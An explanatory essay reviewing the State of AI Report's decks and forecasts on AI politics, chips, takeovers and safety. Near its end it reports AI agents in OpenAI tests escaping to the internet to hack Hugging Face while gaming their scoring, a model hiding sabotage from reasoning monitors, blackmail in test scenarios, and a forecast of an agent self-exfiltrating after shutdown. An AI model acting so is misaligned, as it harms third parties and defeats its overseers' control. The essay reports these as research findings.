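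Clearview, an American startup, had copied billions of photos from Facebook, YouTube and other sites and licensed a face search engine to more than 600 law enforcement agencies. Benaich and Hogarth note that Google or Facebook could easily have built the same thing but had held back over privacy and misuse. Their restraint had little effect once another company was willing to build it. The ACLU sued Clearview under an Illinois law that requires consent for collecting biometric data. Facebook had just settled a case under the same law for $650 million.

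Slide 138 describes a British case, but it was out of date when the report appeared. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had challenged South Wales Police over cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The force had used them about 50 times and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Benaich and Hogarth write that judges ruled against him, as the High Court did in September 2019. But the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds in *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020) on 11 August 2020, seven weeks before the report came out.

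The appeal judges held that the police had too much discretion, because no clear guidance set out where officers could use the cameras or whom they could put on the list. They also found that the force's data protection assessment was deficient and that the force had breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. But they accepted that the use was proportionate and noted that there was no clear evidence of actual bias.

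The deck also says the High Court imposed a new duty on police to make sure that discrimination is "eliminated". The equality duty dates from 2010, and the High Court found no breach of it. The Court of Appeal took the duty more seriously, but treated it as a duty to investigate possible discrimination, which is less demanding than eliminating it.

Washington State's facial recognition law of March 2020 requires suppliers to open their software to independent tests for unequal accuracy and to plan a fix within 90 days if testers find any. Benaich and Hogarth write that agencies need a warrant to run scans, but the statute requires one mainly for live identification and continuing surveillance. They also point out that the sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for Microsoft, which had supported the bill. Microsoft was helping to write rules for a market in which it competed, although Nguyen's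 job doesn't make the law a bad one.

Researchers also came under some pressure. NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, and authors had to disclose their funding. The conference also set up a team of reviewers with expertise in ethics. Shared code lets other people check the work, but NeurIPS only encouraged authors to share code and data, while *Nature* journals made sharing a condition of publication.

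### Safety and air combat

The phrase "AI safety" appears once in the deck, on slide 37, where it refers to explaining a model's predictions. The slide covers Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs, and a variant that accounts for which inputs cause others. A later slide shows GPT-3 completing sentences about religion in biased ways. No slide deals with alignment, though the deck follows models as they grow from millions to hundreds of billions of parameters.

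The military slides centre on AlphaDogfight, a tournament of simulated air combat held in August 2020 by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A program by Heron Systems, a small defence contractor, beat a human fighter pilot 5–0. It had learned by trial and error, like DeepMind's Go and StarCraft programs, and it flew very close to its opponent while firing continuously, at high risk to its own plane. Benaich and Hogarth rightly treat this as a case of dual use, since a method developed on games had moved to a military setting within a few years. The result is weaker evidence about real combat, because the simulator gave the program the other plane's exact position, which no pilot has, and its risky flying could not destroy a real aircraft. The US defence secretary, Mark Esper, set 2024 as the date for a contest between real planes.

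### Huawei, TSMC and the CHIPS bill

By 2020, American restrictions also covered chips that foreign companies made abroad. A May 2020 rule required any company that used American chipmaking equipment to get a US licence before supplying certain chips to Huawei, the Chinese phone and network company. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes advanced chips designed by other firms, depended on that equipment, so it stopped taking Huawei's orders on 15 May.

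Huawei had just become the world's biggest seller of smartphones. It could design its own AI chips, but according to slide 156, only TSMC could make chips with the newest process, 5-nanometre. Huawei turned instead to SMIC, a Shanghai manufacturer whose entire revenue was about equal to TSMC's research budget.

China spent money on closing the gap. It had a new state-backed chip fund of $29 billion, according to slide 157, and two government-backed companies had hired more than 100 TSMC engineers, with offers of up to two and a half times their yearly pay, according to slide 158. The fund dates from October 2019 and the companies from 2017 and 2019, so all three predate the Huawei rule, though the deck's order makes them look like a response to it. China was reacting to several years of American pressure, and the new rule gave it a stronger reason to continue.

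In 2020, Benaich and Hogarth put China's chip imports at $200 billion a year, although their 2018 deck had put them at $260 billion. The 2020 figure is too low, because Chinese customs recorded just over $300 billion of integrated-circuit imports in 2019. China's dependence on imported chips was therefore about 50% greater than the slide suggests.

The United States had a similar weakness. Its companies designed over half of the world's advanced chips, but only 12% of manufacturing took place there. TSMC agreed to build a $12 billion plant in Arizona that would start making 5-nanometre chips in 2024. It planned to start making the next generation in Taiwan in 2022, so the American plant would already be behind when it opened. Senators from both parties proposed the CHIPS for America Act, with $22 billion for domestic manufacturing and research. The bill addressed American chip designers'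 dependence on TSMC's factories, but not TSMC's dependence on American tools, which had made the controls on Huawei work.

### Takeovers and the case against selling Arm

Governments were also giving themselves more power over acquisitions, as Hogarth had predicted in his essay. Slide 161 lists three examples. Germany could review non-EU purchases of 10% or more of a robotics, AI or chip company, down from 25%. Japan required foreign investors to report stakes of 10% in listed companies. Britain extended its powers to deals for AI companies with revenue of as little as £1 million.

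The direction is right, but two details are wrong. Germany didn't introduce its specific rules for AI, robotics and chips until 2021, with a threshold of 20%, and Japan had already cut its threshold to 1% for sensitive industries by the time the deck came out. The claim on slide 160 that the "vast majority of acquisitions have been blocked" is also too strong. The slide lists seven prominent deals, five of them as blocked, and leaves out the many chip mergers that went through without attracting attention.

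NVIDIA had agreed to buy Arm, the Cambridge company whose designs are in nearly every smartphone. Hermann Hauser, who had helped to spin Arm out of the computer maker Acorn in 1990, opposed the sale. He expected job losses like those after NVIDIA bought Icera, a Bristol chip company, in 2011. He argued that Arm, which sold designs to NVIDIA's competitors, would lose its neutrality if NVIDIA owned it. He also feared that American ownership would let the US government decide who could use Arm's designs, and that this would split the company into an American Arm and a Chinese one.

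The neutrality argument is the most convincing. Arm had belonged to SoftBank, a Japanese investor, since 2016, so the sale would not have ended British ownership. But NVIDIA, unlike SoftBank, competed with Arm's customers. Hauser's point about American control is weaker than it looks, because the Huawei rule had just shown that the US government could restrict a foreign company's sales without owning any of it. Benaich also had a financial interest in the outcome, as a shareholder in Graphcore, a British competitor of NVIDIA. The deck's forecast that the deal would fail proved correct when NVIDIA abandoned it in 2022.

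## How the forecasts and omissions look now

Each deck ends with forecasts for the next twelve months, which the authors grade in the next edition. The first three decks contain 22 forecasts, nine of them about politics, safety or compute. Benaich's public scorecard of every forecast and grade, the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), lists four of the nine as hits and five as misses, a success rate of 44%. The other thirteen, mostly about research and business, have a success rate of 73% if partial hits count as half.

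| Deck | Forecast | Grade | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | "A lab located in China makes a significant research breakthrough" | Hit | Chinese labs won a video-recognition contest and trained an ImageNet model in four minutes |
| 2018 | US and Chinese technology companies buy European machine learning companies for over $5 billion in total | Miss | "Did not happen" |
| 2018 | The government of an OECD country blocks a US or Chinese purchase of a leading machine learning company worth over $100 million | Miss | "Did not happen" |
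| 2018 | Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies becomes "an explicit part of the trade war" | Miss | "Did not happen" |
| 2018 | A major research institution "goes dark", withholding key work "due to geopolitical concerns" | Hit | A non-disclosure policy at one institute; GPT-2 |
| 2019 | At least one major AI company makes "a substantial change to their governance model" | Miss | "Nope, business as usual" |
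| 2020 | The race for larger language models produces "the first 10 trillion parameter model" | Hit | Microsoft demonstrated training at up to 32 trillion |
| 2020 | Chinese and European defence AI startups together raise over $100 million, in response to US military investment | Miss | Funding did not reach this level "yet" |
| 2020 | NVIDIA "does not end up completing its acquisition of Arm" | Hit | Deal unfinished and under investigation |

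The State of AI Report (2026) audits this record, acknowledges that its authors grade their own forecasts, and advises readers to be suspicious of partial hits. None of these nine forecasts is a partial hit, but some of the full hits deserve the same suspicion.

### Early on chips and defence

The chip forecast was early, though perhaps by less than its grade suggests. Its deadline was the end of June 2019. In October 2018 the US Commerce Department added Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese maker of memory chips, to a list of companies facing restrictions on American sales, and Jinhua's Taiwanese partner, UMC, suspended their joint work. The department added Huawei to the list in May 2019. TSMC decided that it could keep supplying Huawei, because the rules then covered foreign-made goods only if more than a quarter of their value came from controlled American parts or technology. Access to Taiwanese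 chipmakers was therefore already in question, although American officials said both cases were about security or stolen secrets, not trade.

The rule that cut Huawei off from TSMC came in May 2020, ten and a half months after the forecast's deadline. The South Korean part of the forecast took until October 2022, when American export controls covered the factories that Samsung and SK Hynix ran in China. Both companies needed exemptions to keep equipping them.

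The audit uses this forecast to show that the misses were mostly about timing. According to the audit, chips were at the centre of export controls by 2022, but the Huawei slides in the 2020 deck already describe much of what the forecast had predicted. A warning nearly two years ahead would have been more useful to Huawei than one that came true on schedule.

The defence forecast missed by weeks. In November 2021, a month after Benaich and Hogarth graded it, the German startup Helsing announced that it had raised about €100 million, more than the forecast had required of all Chinese and European companies combined. Benaich and Hogarth had expected Europe to respond to American military spending, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 probably did far more for European defence startups.

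### A lab that "goes dark"

This forecast got its grade because of two organisations. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of very capable AI. In November 2018 MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed by default", meaning that results would stay internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because release would help with safety. Its director, Nate Soares, gave two reasons, neither related to rivalry between countries: the work might help other people build powerful AI sooner, and he wanted researchers to be able to think without asking whether each idea was safe to share.

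The other was OpenAI, which had released only part of GPT-2. Its announcement listed misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam among the possible abuses. It came closest to geopolitics in mentioning that some of those already abusing online platforms were political actors.

Both organisations withheld work, but not for the reason in the forecast. The audit defines a partial hit as one that was "directionally right but failed a specific condition", which fits this case. Regrading the forecast as a partial hit would lower the 2018 deck's score from 44% to 38%. Benaich and Hogarth caution on that edition's current web page that a later event on the same topic "would not necessarily meet the original prediction".

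The motive for secrecy affects who gets to see the work. A lab that hides its work from a rival country may be willing to share it with its own government, whereas MIRI was worried about anyone who might use its research to build dangerous AI.

### Two more generous grades

The 2020 forecast of a 10-trillion-parameter model has a similar problem. Microsoft had shown that its software could run training for a 32-trillion-parameter model, but it had not produced a finished model of that size. In the 2021 deck, Benaich and Hogarth admit that it was unclear whether such models would learn anything better. They also restate the forecast as requiring a "dense" model, one that uses all its parameters for every input, which the original did not require. Microsoft's demonstration doesn't really satisfy either version. Alibaba described a 10-trillion-parameter model on 8 October 2021, a week after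 the forecast's twelve months ended, but it was not dense.

According to the audit, the wording of a forecast never changes after publication. Yet the scorecard lists a 2023 forecast that a company "acquires or builds" a chip business, with a note that the 2024 deck had broadened the forecast.

The race to build larger language models continued, as forecast, but parameter count became a poor measure of it because developers also trained their models on far more text. According to the State of AI Report, OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 1.4 trillion for Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022.

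The forecast of a Chinese breakthrough is hard to grade because it doesn't define "significant". In the four-minute result, researchers at Tencent and Hong Kong Baptist University used 1,024 GPUs to train AlexNet, then six years old. This was impressive engineering but hardly a research breakthrough. Later evidence of a Chinese breakthrough is much stronger. DeepSeek's R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning and coding tests, and in July 2026 another Chinese model, Kimi K3, took first place in web development on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes.

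### Takeovers and the end of the Arm deal

Neither of the 2018 forecasts on takeovers came true in time. American companies kept buying European AI companies, but usually for much less than the forecast implied. AMD paid $665 million for Finland's Silo AI in 2024, less than a seventh of the forecast's $5 billion threshold.

Benaich and Hogarth correctly predicted that NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of Arm, but they claimed success too soon. In October 2021, they said the deal had missed its deadline. NVIDIA had said in September 2020 that the deal would take about 18 months, so it still had until about March 2022.

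The British government ordered a full investigation of NVIDIA's purchase of Arm in November 2021, citing competition and national security. In December the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop it, on grounds close to Hauser's neutrality argument. The regulators' opposition led NVIDIA and SoftBank to abandon the deal in February 2022, and SoftBank listed Arm in New York the following year.

Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm comes close to the forecast of a blocked takeover, although Arm is a chip designer rather than an AI company and no government formally blocked the deal. It doesn't fit AI nationalism well, because a US government that cared most about national champions would have welcomed the purchase, but a US agency sued to block it.

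### Who controls the companies

The verdict on the governance forecast, "Nope, business as usual", was fair. OpenAI had set up its capped-profit company three months before the forecast, and nothing comparable happened in the following year.

The changes came later and differed between companies. According to the 2021 deck, Google blocked DeepMind's attempt to become a nonprofit, and oversight of DeepMind's ethics passed from an independent board to one inside Google. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had just founded, registered as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. It planned a committee of people unconnected to the company or its backers, which would have the final say on who sat on its board.

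OpenAI changed its structure again in October 2025. It had proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company but withdrew that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It became a public benefit corporation instead and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit still appoints the directors but owns about a quarter of the company, slightly less than Microsoft does.

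### Alignment enters the report

The 2021 report was the first to discuss alignment, in five slides on AI safety. The slides started with Ajeya Cotra's estimate of when somebody would be able and willing to train AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution. Cotra, of Open Philanthropy, assumed that a model using about as much computation as a human brain would probably be enough, then projected cheaper chips and better algorithms. Her median estimate was 2052. Benaich and Hogarth asked whether, if she was right, too few people were working to make the arrival of such AI go well.

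The State of AI Report counted fewer than 100 alignment researchers at seven leading organisations, some of them academic. Its opening summary instead says that fewer than 50 people work on AI safety at the major labs. Both figures could be right if the remaining researchers were at universities. But the count covers only long-term alignment research, and a footnote excludes safety work on nearer-term problems. Anyone who read only the summary would think the labs had almost nobody working on any kind of safety.

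Jack Clark, who reviewed the 2019 and 2020 decks, was among those who left OpenAI for Anthropic, and the deck has two slides on the new company. Anthropic's arrival may have done as much as any technical result to put alignment on the agenda. The deck forecast that Anthropic would establish itself within a year as a third major lab alongside OpenAI and DeepMind. The 2022 report graded that a miss, but Benaich now describes the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

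The State of AI Report (2022) gave safety its own chapter and defined the subject as "Identifying and mitigating catastrophic risks" from highly capable future systems. Benaich puts the number of safety researchers at large labs that year at about 300. The 2021 count covered only alignment and included universities, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that the field had tripled.

By 2026 the chapter reported real failures. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes an incident during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two safety organisations, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack after OpenAI accidentally set them impossible tasks. Some identified cheating the scoring system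 in this way as unethical and outside their remit, but took part anyway. The agents pursued a badly specified goal in ways their developers did not intend, which is very close to the problem that the first three decks left out.

In the 2020 deck, "AI safety" meant explaining a model's predictions. The 2026 edition also reports OpenAI sabotage tests in which GPT-6 Astra hid harmful side tasks better than earlier models when monitors saw only its written reasoning, but almost never succeeded when they also saw its actions. A model's own account of its reasoning is therefore a poor safeguard by itself. More encouragingly, Anthropic cut blackmail in fictional scenarios from 65% to 19% by training models on documents that explain its values.

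The scorecard lists only two of the first 22 forecasts under safety, one about what labs publish and one about how companies govern themselves. Three of the nine forecasts for 2027 are under that heading, including one that an agent will copy itself out of its environment and keep running after its developers shut down the original.

### Hogarth's call to slow down

Hogarth was aware of safety concerns in 2018. In *AI Nationalism*, he quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin asking about machine learning systems, "Are they safe?" But most of the essay is about how countries could avoid falling behind.

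In April 2023 he published an essay in the Financial Times, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. He argued that a few companies were racing to build systems far more capable than people, without democratic oversight or any reliable way to control them. He cited the 2021 count of alignment researchers as evidence that little effort was going into the problem. He suggested confining such work to a highly secure facility and banning it everywhere else until researchers could prove the systems safe.

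This partly reverses his 2018 position, since the national funding he favoured then would tend to speed up the race. But in both essays he wanted governments to have much more say over what the leading labs did.

In June 2023 the British government made Hogarth chair of its new AI taskforce, which had £100 million to spend. Data Phoenix's *The State of the State of AI Report compiles half a decade* (2023) links the appointment to his departure from the State of AI Report. Hogarth stayed on as chair when the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities.

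Benaich has remained an investor and is more optimistic. In October 2026 he wrote that he was "most excited about" research into AI that helps to build AI, and that he expected many of today's weaknesses "to be learned away". His main safety recommendation is that American labs make defensive tools reliably available to their customers. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the break-in, commercial models refused to process the attack code, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

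He is more reserved about slowing AI development, which several leaders and employees of the top labs had called for by then. He says they would have to settle who could require a pause, what would allow work to restart and how anyone would check. He adds that "it won't be easy" but doesn't take a side.

### Compute and researchers in 2026

The first deck's point that money limits progress has held up well. Benaich puts the 2026 capital spending of four American cloud companies at about $733 billion. The European Union is initially contributing €1 billion to its planned AI "gigafactories", a programme that seeks up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private money. Benaich acknowledges that these figures measure different things, but the gap is very large.

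Two trends from the 2020 deck, cheaper results and higher spending, have also continued. Benaich cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of running a model to reach a fixed test score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The companies that can spend the most are still increasing their budgets.

The United States had the most data centres of any country in 2025 and China came second, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), though a count of sites is a poor measure of the chips inside them. The two countries' best models are close, with the index giving the top American model an Arena score of 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464. By the standard formula for such ratings, users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Users' votes are a limited test of ability, but the small gap suggests that the loop described in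 the 2018 State of AI Report, in which the biggest spender pulls ever further ahead, was too simple.

US export controls now apply to AI models themselves. In June 2026 a US directive barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all users to comply, and announced on 1 July that it had restored access. When Hogarth warned about client states in 2018, he focused more on lost tax revenue than on the US government suddenly cutting off access.

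The flow of talent has shifted towards China, mainly among newer researchers. MacroPolo repeated its NeurIPS study for the 2022 conference and found that 47% of the top group had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% in 2019. The share working in China rose from 11% to 28%, while the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%. But few Chinese researchers already in the United States had left. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace looked up 100 Chinese researchers from the 2019 group who had been working at American institutions and found that 87 were still at one.
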